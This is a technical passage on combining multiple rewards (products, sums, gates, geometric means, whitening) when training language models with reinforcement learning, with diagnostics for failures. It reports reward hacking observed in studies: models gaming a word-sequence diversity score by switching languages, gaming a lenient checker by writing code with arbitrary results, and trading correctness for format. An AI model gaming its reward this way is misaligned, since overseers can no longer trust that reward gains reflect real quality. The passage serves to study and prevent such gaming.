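GR3 also multiplies correctness by a brevity score, but it did not collapse. Its brevity score is 0.60 at twice the average length, whereas the AND rule's is 0 for any answer of 200 tokens or more. A long correct answer still earns most of the reward under GR3, so the model can become more concise gradually. The reward for a correct answer that fails the secondary test matters more than whether the rule is a product.

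### What a gate needs

The gate requires one reward that clearly has priority. That suits correctness and brevity, but not two qualities where failing either one should rule out the output, such as a drug's binding and solubility. Li, Woo and colleagues leave open the case of several primary rewards, and their proofs cover only two 0/1 rewards.

If the priority is not obvious, one proposed method is to train the model briefly on each reward alone and prioritize the reward that moves it least. Movement is the KL divergence per token from the starting model, averaged over the trained model's own outputs, which gives heavy weight to new behaviour such as bare guessing. In the reported tests, the auxiliary rewards moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. The method requires one training run of 300 steps per reward. It relies on at least one reward having no unusual shortcut,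 and a reward that barely moves the model may still be the wrong goal.

Training with a gate can shorten wrong answers as well as correct ones. After training with the gate, 39% of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. The gate gave these answers no reward, but brevity evidently carried over to problems that the model could not solve. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 31.0% to 28.2% for the smaller model and from 50.3% to 43.8% for the larger one. Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model kept accuracy between 25% and 28%, so the exact value of λ mattered little.

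Graded primary rewards need a smooth gate. When Li, Lou and colleagues applied a length penalty only to chat answers above a threshold reward, every threshold gave worse results than plain GRPO, and answers became too short. Verma used a smooth gate for a model that answers questions by searching. The primary reward was F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, and the auxiliary total A rewarded answers based on the retrieved text and penalised wasteful searches:

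$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A$$

The weight on A is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. With an ungated sum, the training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma reports that the gate stopped this, although two later evaluations of the gated model measured its accuracy at 30.8% and 23.1%. The penalties in A also need a limit, because if A is −1.5, a perfect answer earns 1 − 1.10 = −0.10, which is less than the 0 that a completely wrong answer earns.

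A gate cannot help a model that almost never earns the primary reward. When every output in a group earns 0, the group provides no training signal, a problem that also arises with a product of many checks. Verma advises starting with supervised warm-up, partial credit or a curriculum, and adding the gate once the model succeeds on a meaningful fraction of its attempts.

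## Comparing multiplication with addition in side-by-side tests

The most direct way to test whether multiplying rewards helps is to train the same generator once on their sum and once on their product. Besides the molecule experiments described earlier, at least five studies have done this with language models. In three, the rewards mostly check whether parts of an answer are right. The other two use graded scores for qualities such as diversity and relevance.

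### Multiplying checks of correctness

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model first decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, reasons if necessary, and then answers. The first reward is 1 if that decision was right and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of checks the reasoning passes when a separate language model checks it for sound logic, factual accuracy and agreement with the final answer. The third is 1 for a correct answer. The total reward is 0.9 times the product of these three, plus 0.1 times a reward for correct formatting.

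Replacing the product of the three rewards with their average lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 46.1% on MathVision, a set of maths problems with pictures. Accuracy also fell by 3.1 points on LogicVista, which tests visual logic, and by 2.3 points on MMMU, which covers many university subjects. When the model correctly decides to reason and passes every check on its reasoning but gives a wrong answer, the average is 0.67, twice what it is for a lucky guess that skips the reasoning. The product is zero in both cases.

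Averaging the rewards worked less well than training on the answer reward alone. The average scored 46.1% on MathVision and 60.7% on LogicVista, compared with 47.3% and 61.4% for the answer reward. Using only the answer reward is the same as using a weighted sum with all the weight on that reward, so tuning the weights could have achieved at least these higher scores. The product beat the average by 3.3 points on MathVision and 3.1 on LogicVista, but it beat the answer reward alone by only 2.1 and 2.4 points.

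Whether the scores were continuous or pass-or-fail mattered about as much as the rule for combining them. With continuous scores, accuracy was 47.5%, 59.4% and 62.8% on the three benchmarks. The last two are lower than the results for the average of pass-or-fail scores. Shu and colleagues explain that continuous scores add noise because a language model cannot reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8.

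In *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a multiplied reward on a smart-home assistant that remembers a household's habits. For each request, the assistant has to change its stored memories, use one of them to rewrite the command, or leave memory alone. Their method, PRISM, gives a reward of 0 if the assistant chooses the wrong type of response. Otherwise, the reward is 0.7 times the product of three pass-or-fail judgements, plus 0.3 times a score for how confidently the assistant chose the right type. A language model makes the judgements, which cover the logic of the command, details such as the room and device, and whether the assistant refuses to remember things it should not.

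With a four-billion-parameter model, replacing the product with a sum lowered accuracy from 61.95% to 57.33%, a difference of 18 of the 389 test requests. The gap came from requests that depend on a stored memory, where the model trained on the product got 129 of 220 right and the one trained on the sum got 110. The model trained on the sum did slightly better on requests to add or delete a memory, getting 86 of 116 right against 84.

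The sum in this test ranges from 0 to 3 and the product from 0 to 1, so replacing the product with the sum also cut the confidence score's share of the maximum reward from 30% to 12.5%. This probably explains little of the drop, because removing the confidence score altogether lowered performance by only one point. Raising its weight to 0.7, however, lowered performance by 4.1 points, almost as much as replacing the product did.

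Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, reports the largest gap, for a 14-billion-parameter assistant that answers financial advisers' questions by calling software tools. The assistant's correctness score is the product of three parts: whether every tool it called exists, the share of required tools it called, and the accuracy of the parameters it passed to them. Rewards for format, efficiency and regulatory compliance are added to this score. The assistant completed 88% of tasks with the product and 80% with the sum of the same three parts. Rewarding only overall success gave 82%, so a simpler reward also beat the sum, as in the image experiment.

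Multiplying checks can leave a model with almost no reward to learn from, as happened when the AND rule collapsed in Li and colleagues' experiments. Two of the studies reduced that risk before reinforcement learning began. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 400,000 worked examples and removed problems that were trivial or unsolvable. Liu also fine-tuned first, after which 45% of sampled outputs had a correctness product above zero, rising to 78% by the end of training.

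### Multiplying graded scores

The results are closer for DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, which multiplies an answer's quality by its diversity. A learned reward model scores quality. A classifier decides which answers to the same prompt say essentially the same thing, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If a model writes four jokes about programming and two use the same pun on "bug", those two each have a diversity of 0.67 and the other two each have a diversity of 1.

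The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users. Before adding the quality and diversity scores, they rescaled them to the same mean and spread. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbot answers, the product had a length-corrected win rate of 55.2%, compared with 53.2% for the sum. On ArenaHard, a similar benchmark, the sum was slightly ahead in both categories tested. On a diversity test, both versions produced more than five distinct answers per prompt, while training on quality alone produced about two.

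Omitting GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation made more difference than the combining rule. DARLING leaves this step out to avoid magnifying noise. Restoring it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate of the model trained on the product from 55.2% to 51.6% and the number of distinct answers from 5.5 to 3.4. Omitting it also raised the win rate of the model trained on quality alone from 48.7% to 52.6%, so part of DARLING's lead over ordinary GRPO does not come from rewarding diversity.

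The same paper shows that a product does not protect against a score that measures the wrong thing. In one test, the researchers replaced the classifier with a diversity score equal to the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer to the prompt. In chat, this gave similar win rates but only 3.6 distinct answers per prompt. In mathematics, where the quality reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model learned to exploit the score by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

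| Training reward in mathematics (Qwen3-4B-Base) | Accuracy on one attempt | Problems solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × word-sequence diversity | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × diversity judged by the classifier | 26.9% | 61.0% |

A wrong answer earned nothing, however unusual its wording, while a correct one earned its diversity score, the share of its word sequences that were unique. Adding irrelevant text that raised this share from 50% to 80% would therefore raise a correct answer's reward from 0.5 to 0.8. The researchers did not train an additive version in mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the scores would have led to more gaming.

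In an older comparison, *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) used formulas instead of a learned reward model. They tried to reproduce a large reward model's judgements from a few simple measurements. For open-ended questions, they multiplied an answer's length in hundreds of words, the share of its three-word sequences that are unique, and its relevance to the question. For questions with a definite answer, they replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer.

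Multiplying the length score by the share of unique three-word sequences gives roughly the number of distinct sequences divided by 100, because a text has almost as many three-word sequences as words. Suppose a 100-word answer has 95 distinct sequences, which gives it a length score of 1 and a uniqueness score of 0.97. If the model writes the whole answer twice, the length score doubles to 2 and the uniqueness score falls to 0.49. The sum rewards this repetition, rising from 1.97 to 2.49, while the product hardly changes, going from 0.97 to 0.98.

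The trained models differed in the same way. With the product, answers averaged 165 tokens and had a repetition score of 0.08, compared with 199 tokens and 0.11 with the sum. Win rates on AlpacaEval were almost equal, at 37.2% and 36.2%. The product also preserved the model's score of 34.9 on SuperNI, a collection of standard language tasks, whereas the sum lowered it to 31.4.

### The results in one table

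The column "Simpler reward" gives the result of training on the answer reward alone for SAIL-RL, on overall success for ToolRLA and on quality alone for DARLING. The last column estimates the 95% margin of error in the difference between the two models due to the choice of test questions. For ArenaHard, it combines the published error bars. The other margins are based on the number of test questions and treat the two models' results as independent. Because both models answer the same questions, the true margins are probably somewhat narrower.

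| Study | Measure | Simpler reward | Sum | Product | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-RL | MathVision | 47.3 | 46.1 | 49.4 | +3.3 | – |
| | LogicVista | 61.4 | 60.7 | 63.8 | +3.1 | – |
| | MMMU | – | 63.8 | 66.1 | +2.3 | – |
| PRISM | Correct responses | – | 57.33 | 61.95 | +4.62 | ±6.9 |
| ToolRLA | Tasks completed | 82 | 80 | 88 | +8 | ±4.5 |
| | Tool errors (lower is better) | 21 | 22 | 15 | −7 | – |
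| DARLING | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 48.7 | 53.2 | 55.2 | +2.0 | ±4.9 |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 57.0 | 60.8 | 65.3 | +4.5 | ±4.7 |
| | ArenaHard, creative writing | 61.1 | 69.2 | 68.8 | −0.4 | ±4.9 |
| | ArenaHard, hard prompts | 33.9 | 32.7 | 31.1 | −1.6 | ±3.7 |
| | Distinct answers per prompt | 2.08 | 5.23 | 5.49 | +0.26 | – |
| Kim and Seo | AlpacaEval | – | 36.2 | 37.2 | +1.0 | ±4.7 |
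| | SuperNI | – | 31.4 | 34.9 | +3.5 | – |

### How far to trust the differences

Among the differences that the table lists with a margin, only ToolRLA's is larger than its margin. That result comes from 500 queries that Liu cannot release, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

The margins also don't account for chance in training. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds can produce noticeably different models, and none of the five studies reports an average over several runs of each version. SAIL-RL offers indirect evidence. Shu and colleagues trained four versions with slightly different weights on the three reasoning checks, and the versions' scores differed by at most 0.9 points on each benchmark. The gaps between product and sum are more than three times as large, so chance in training is unlikely to explain them.

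A more serious weakness is that none of the studies reports a search for the sum's best weights, though Wang and colleagues tried nine in the log-sigmoid experiments. The right weights are hard to guess. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. When syntax received 60% of the reward weight, the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward, because the model had settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. A sum with untuned weights may therefore do badly because of those weights, rather than because adding rewards is a worse way to combine them.

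The tests also scale their scores differently. SAIL-RL's three scores lie between 0 and 1 in both the sum and the product. DARLING's additive version standardises both scores, but its product rescales only diversity, so the two versions differ in more than the combining rule. In Kim and Seo's reward, length has no upper limit, so it can outweigh everything else in a sum.

Multiplication beats addition most consistently when failing one check makes the whole output wrong, as when a command is sent to the wrong device. But the rewards in these tests are mostly rules or a language model's pass-or-fail verdicts. Only DARLING multiplies by a reward model of the kind that learns from human preferences, and its results are mixed. The other four studies are therefore of little use to a developer who wants to multiply learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

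All five studies multiply the scores without exponents. Positive exponents would make no difference in PRISM, because its three scores are always 0 or 1. For graded scores, the closest evidence comes from the molecule experiment of Gao and colleagues, which used an equally weighted geometric mean. No published side-by-side test seems to have trained a text generator on graded scores with unequal exponents. The geometric mean in the reward of *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the probabilities of the tokens in a reference answer, not the scores of several reward models.

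### A fair test

A developer can run a better comparison on their own task. Suppose the task is to train an assistant on helpfulness and harmlessness.

1. **Use the same scores in both versions.** Convert each raw reward to a score between 0 and 1 with a reference value for each prompt, and apply any floor to both versions. The combining rule is then the only difference between the rewards.

2. **Sweep the weights.** Try helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the sum, and the same five as exponents for the geometric mean. Choose the best weight for each rule on one set of prompts and report results on another. Otherwise, the winner's score will be partly luck. If nine equally good models had independent errors on 805 prompts, the best of them would appear about 2.6 points better than it really is.

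3. **Match the distance from the starting model.** The same β can move the policy much further under one rule than under the other. Train each version at several values of β, measure the KL divergence from the starting model, and compare policies at equal divergence. If training uses no KL penalty, as in SAIL-RL, compare saved checkpoints instead.

4. **Use a judge that played no part in training.** The judge should also have learned from different data, or it may share the reward models' errors. DARLING meets the first condition, with one model for the quality reward and another, GPT-4o, to judge the answers.

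5. **Report each quality separately.** Give the average helpfulness, the average harmlessness and the share of answers that are acceptable on both. The averages alone can hide lopsided answers, and the joint share alone favors the product.

6. **Repeat the training.** Run the chosen settings with at least three random seeds. About 4,800 test prompts are enough to bring the margin from the choice of prompts down to 2 points when win rates are near 50%. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt usually reduces the number needed.

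The results might look like this, at equal KL divergence and averaged over three seeds:

| Training reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Acceptable on both | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 48% | 46–50% |
| Sum, best weights (0.3 and 0.7) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 55% | 53–57% |
| Geometric mean, best weights (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 57% | 56–58% |

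The geometric mean appears to be nine points better than the equally weighted sum. Tuning the sum's weights reduces the gap to two points, which is within the variation between seeds. In this invented case, the developer could use either rule. The geometric mean would still have one practical advantage if its equal weights had worked without a search, and the sweep results would show whether they had.

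## Finding out why a multiplied reward has gone wrong

When training on a multiplied reward stalls, or the reward rises while the outputs get worse, developers can seldom find the cause from the combined reward alone. A product of 0.01 can come from a bad output, from a reward model that scored a good output too low, or from two models that penalised the same flaw. Developers need the separate scores to tell these cases apart, so the training program should record them from the first step.

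### Good outputs that one model vetoes

A false veto happens when a reward model wrongly scores a good output near zero. In a weighted sum, the mistake costs the output that model's share of the reward. In a product it costs nearly everything, and each added model is another chance for it to happen. If each of n models makes this mistake on a fraction e of good outputs, independently of the others, then

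$$\text{share of good outputs vetoed} = 1-(1-e)^n$$

| Mistakes per model | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 14% | 26% | 45% | 70% |

If eight models make the mistake independently, each can make it on only 0.6% of good outputs to keep the total at 5%. The total depends on how much their mistakes overlap. At a rate of 5% per model, it is 5% if all eight misjudge the same outputs and 40% if no two misjudge the same output.

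The geometric mean reduces the effect of a false veto as long as the vetoing model's score is above zero. Suppose seven models give a good output 0.9, and the eighth gives it 0.01 when it should also have given 0.9. The error lowers the product from 0.43 to 0.005, but lowers the equally weighted geometric mean only from 0.90 to 0.51.

Published error rates are often well above 5%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers of maths answers reject 14% of correct responses on average, often because the answer is in an unexpected format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. One learned reward model rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Another checker rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Vetoes from that checker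 would fall mainly on prompts where correct answers are already rare, leaving more groups without signal.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a checker and trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formula notation. The models learned more slowly but ended at a similar level because they stopped using that notation. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. A false veto that follows a pattern can therefore appear in the logs as a dip in reward, followed by a recovery and an odd change of style.

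Wrong acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the models learned to write code followed by an arbitrary result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A developer who loosens an overly strict reward model should therefore check that the generator can't exploit the change to get wrong outputs accepted at will.

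The clearest sign of a false veto is an output with one score near zero and high scores from all the other models. One remedy is to recheck only those outputs. *TinyV* (2025) does this for maths, using a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, but nobody has reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

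The same idea works for learned scores if a veto requires two models to agree. If each model misjudges 5% of good outputs independently, both misjudge the same one 0.25% of the time, and the share of good outputs wrongly vetoed across eight qualities falls from 34% to 2%. But real judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, while independent errors would give less than 0.1%. With that correlation, two judges would both misjudge a good output 2.1% of the time, and the share wrongly vetoed would fall only to about 16%. Requiring agreement also lets more bad outputs through. If each model independently misses 10% of them, 19% escape the veto, compared with 10% for a single model.

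Scaling can cause false vetoes even when no reward model is wrong. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of items, uses min-max scaling within each group and applies a small floor before taking a weighted geometric mean. With four objectives, this can put half of a group of eight lists at the floor, even when every list is good.

### Small errors in low scores

A drop in one score from 0.9 to 0.85 lowers the product by about 6%, but a drop of the same size from 0.1 to 0.05 halves it. The absolute change in reward depends on which version of the reward the generator trains on. The table gives this change when the other score is 0.9 and the weights are equal.

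| Reward | Slip from 0.9 to 0.85 | Slip from 0.1 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Product | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Geometric mean | −0.025 | −0.088 |
| Logarithm of the geometric mean | −0.029 | −0.347 |

An error of a given size lowers the plain product by the same amount whether the affected score is low or high, because the loss is the error times the other score. But an error in a low score can still change which output wins. Suppose answers A and B have helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and both should score 0.1 for harmlessness. Their products are 0.09 and 0.06. If the harmlessness model mistakenly gives A 0.05, A's product drops to 0.045 and B overtakes it. If both answers should have scored 0.9 for harmlessness, the same error would leave A far ahead, at 0.77 against 0.54. This noise matters most when a whole group of outputs scores low on one quality, because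 GRPO removes the scale of the rewards.

*RVPO* tests how noise affects rules that emphasise low scores. In the test, a three-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions, and a language model judged each answer against several pass-or-fail criteria. The researchers corrupted the verdicts on one weak criterion with random errors at a rate of 50%. When the combined reward was the minimum score, that criterion's influence on it rose from 0.9 to 2.1 times an equal share, compared with a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 under *RVPO*'s soft minimum. A judge that wrongly failed a quarter of the passing answers had a smaller effect, raising the influence to 1.17 times an equal share under the minimum and 1.06 under the soft minimum.

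Neither rule is a product, though both give more weight to low scores, as a geometric mean does. The corruption had no detectable effect on the final medical benchmark scores, which changed by less than 0.01. But the errors were random, so the generator had no pattern to exploit.

To find this fault, a developer can score the same outputs twice, either by repeating the judgement or by using a reward model trained from another random seed. If the logarithm of the score differs as much between the two scorings of an output as it does between different answers to one prompt, noise is determining the ranking. Averaging four independent scores halves the typical error, so an error of 0.05 becomes 0.025 and lowers a score of 0.1 by a quarter instead of half.

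### Two models that measure the same thing

If two reward models return the same harmlessness score, the product contains the square of that score, which can change how answers are ranked. For example, suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. The first has the higher product, 0.54 against 0.48, but counting harmlessness twice puts the second ahead, 0.38 against 0.32.

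Milder overlap also distorts the product when one reads it as the probability that an output is good on every quality. For two qualities with probabilities of 0.9, the probability of both is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. The product is therefore right only under independence, and the possible range, 0.8 to 0.9 for two qualities, widens quickly with more:

| Qualities at 0.9 each | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
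|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

One proposed correction is whitening, which turns correlated rewards into uncorrelated mixtures, each as close as possible to one of the originals. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, apply it to a weighted sum. Their method, WAS-PO, rescales each reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, estimates the correlations during training, whitens the rewards and then adds them with the chosen weights. For two rewards with weights a ≥ b and correlation ρ, this is the same as adding the unwhitened rewards with the weights

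$$v_{1},\,v_{2}=\frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}\;\pm\;\frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

The plus sign gives the weight of the first reward and the minus sign that of the second. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the weights are:

| Correlation | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 |

When the correlation between the two rewards is above 2ab/(a² + b²), the second weight is negative, and training pushes that reward down. This happened when Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on school maths with a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, which put the threshold at 0.55. They gated the format reward, giving it only for correct answers, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Accuracy reached 0.81, compared with 0.86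 for a baseline that normalises each reward within its group and adds them. The gate had created the correlation, so a developer who uses a gate should not whiten the gated rewards.

In tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO earned 3.8% more training reward than the same baseline and was ahead in all seven random seeds. Its accuracy on new prompts was no better than the baseline's, at 0.438 against 0.446 with three rewards and 0.486 against 0.516 with four. WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, which may account for part of these differences.

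In GEOMA, Gupta and colleagues whiten the rewards before applying a rule such as Nash welfare. They are concerned with opposed rewards as well as redundant ones, because when two rewards such as conciseness and correctness conflict, the trade-off between them can dominate the update. Besides the accuracy gain mentioned earlier, they report 1.5 times the token efficiency of the same kind of baseline.

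Whitening is hard to combine with multiplication. Whitened rewards average zero, so many are negative, and if they are exponentiated to make them positive, their product is just the exponential of their sum. A developer could whiten the logarithms of the scores instead, but a negative weight on a logarithm would become a negative exponent on the score. With an exponent of −2, a harmlessness score of 0.1 would multiply the reward by 100.

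Merging duplicates is safer, and Olaleye and colleagues recommend it too. Averaging the two scores or halving their exponents makes two scores of 0.5 count as 0.5 instead of 0.25. Whitening two identical rewards with equal weights would reduce their joint influence only from 2 to 1.41. Highly correlated models are not necessarily duplicates, since garbled text may score badly on otherwise distinct qualities. Reading some outputs on which the two models disagree is therefore worthwhile before merging them. If a person can explain the disagreement by a real difference in quality, both models should stay.

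### Different failures with the same reward

An output that scores 0.9 on one quality and 0.1 on another has a product of 0.09, the same as an output that scores 0.3 on both, although the first fails on one quality and the second is weak on both. Every rule that reduces several scores to one number produces such ties, and with pass-or-fail checks a product produces more of them than a sum. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, which a sum separates into four levels, while a product gives 0 to seven of them.

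*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how summing rewards can ruin training when two different answers get the same total. As with the brevity reward earlier, the model learns to give the easier answer, which in this case is a wrong answer in the right format. In the paper's maths experiment, correctness, format and length each had a weight of 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The combined reward also kept rising during the collapses that Li and colleagues reported.

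A product would have given zero reward to the wrong answers, but also to correct answers in the wrong format, which risks a collapse like the one with the AND rule.

The remedy of Yuan and colleagues, called AMRP, keeps the sum but recalculates its weights during training. With μᵢ for the running average of reward i, μ̄ for the mean of these averages, σᵢ for the reward's standard deviation and Δᵢ for its latest change, the default weights are

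$$w_i\;\propto\;\operatorname{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\cdot\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\cdot\operatorname{softplus}(-5\Delta_i)$$

Softplus(z) is log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation to max(z, 0). The three factors raise the weight of a reward that lags behind the others, varies widely or has stopped improving. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 90% have the right format, and neither rate is changing. The weights, scaled to average 1, are 1.93 for correctness and 0.07 for format, so a wrong answer in the right format gets almost no reward.

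The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average scores out of 100 on three maths benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier method, and the version used here favours whichever reward is improving fastest.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 26 | 56 | 46 |
| Equal fixed weights | 38 | 94 | 94 | 75 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 46 | 97 | 97 | 80 |
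| DRBO | 51 | 96 | 95 | 81 |
| AMRP | 61 | 70 | 69 | 67 |

AMRP was the only one of these methods that made the model more accurate than before training. It did so by giving up format and length, and it did worse than fixed weights on the equally weighted mean. That is a good trade if accuracy matters most, but the formula doesn't account for how important each reward is, so it would also favour a minor reward that lagged. The second factor also raises the weight of a reward that varies only because of noise.

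In a question-answering task with citations, a Llama model scored 66 for correctness and 85 for citation quality with AMRP, compared with 37 and 81 with fixed weights. With learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were strongly correlated, AMRP gained only about half a point, and the same reward model was used for training and evaluation.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. At the basic setting, a format reward averaging 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward averaging 0.4 keeps 60%. Correctness was higher than with fixed weights in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, each based on one training run.

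Both methods adjust the weights in a sum. A developer could adjust the exponents of a geometric mean in the same way, but this is untested. Multiplication already gives more weight to the lowest score within each output, whereas these methods give more weight to the reward with the lowest average across many outputs.

### What to record

Most of these faults show up in a few measurements, which cost little compared with generating the outputs.

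- **Each score separately.** Plot every model's average and the share of its scores below 0.05. A combined reward that rises while one average falls calls for a closer look.
- **The lowest model.** Count how often each model gives an output its lowest score. Eight equally strict models would each do so 12.5% of the time. If one does so 60% of the time, either the generator is weak on that quality or the model is too harsh, and only a review of the outputs can settle which.
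- **Correlations of the log scores.** Calculate them among answers to the same prompt. Across prompts, two unrelated scores can correlate simply because some prompts are easier.
- **The covariance of each score with the combined reward.** *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) derives a law under which training raises a score when this covariance is positive and lowers it when it is negative. Suppose four answers have helpfulness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and harmlessness scores of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75. The most helpful answer has the highest product and the lowest harmlessness, so the covariance for harmlessness is negative and the model will become less harmless.
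- **Groups without signal.** Count groups in which every output failed separately from groups in which every output earned the maximum. The first kind points to false vetoes or prompts that are too hard, the second to prompts the model has mastered.
- **Human review.** Have people read about 100 vetoed outputs and 100 others at regular intervals. The second sample matters because a gamed score, such as the diversity score that a model raised by switching languages, never triggers a veto.

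The review also gives an estimate of the false-veto rate, the share of good outputs that the reward models veto. Suppose the models veto 3,000 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers judge 20% of the vetoed outputs and 80% of the others to be good. Then 600 of the vetoed outputs and 5,600 of the others are good, so the false-veto rate is 600 out of 6,200, or 9.7%. This rate is easy to confuse with the 20% of vetoed outputs that are good. One audit in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, which does not mean that the checker rejected 38.5% of correct answers.

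Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a checker's accuracy can change as the outputs do. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger.

A developer can also test a combining rule on stored outputs before training. *FACES* (2026) did this for a model that holds emotional-support conversations. A reply counted as a critical failure if its score for support strategy or for outcome was in the bottom quarter. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the replies ranked highly by a weighted sum, and none of those ranked highly by the geometric mean or a gate. The failures were defined by the same scores that the rules combined, so this tests the rule but not the reward models. Human labels on a few hundred stored outputs would test both, and would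 show how many good outputs the product would veto.
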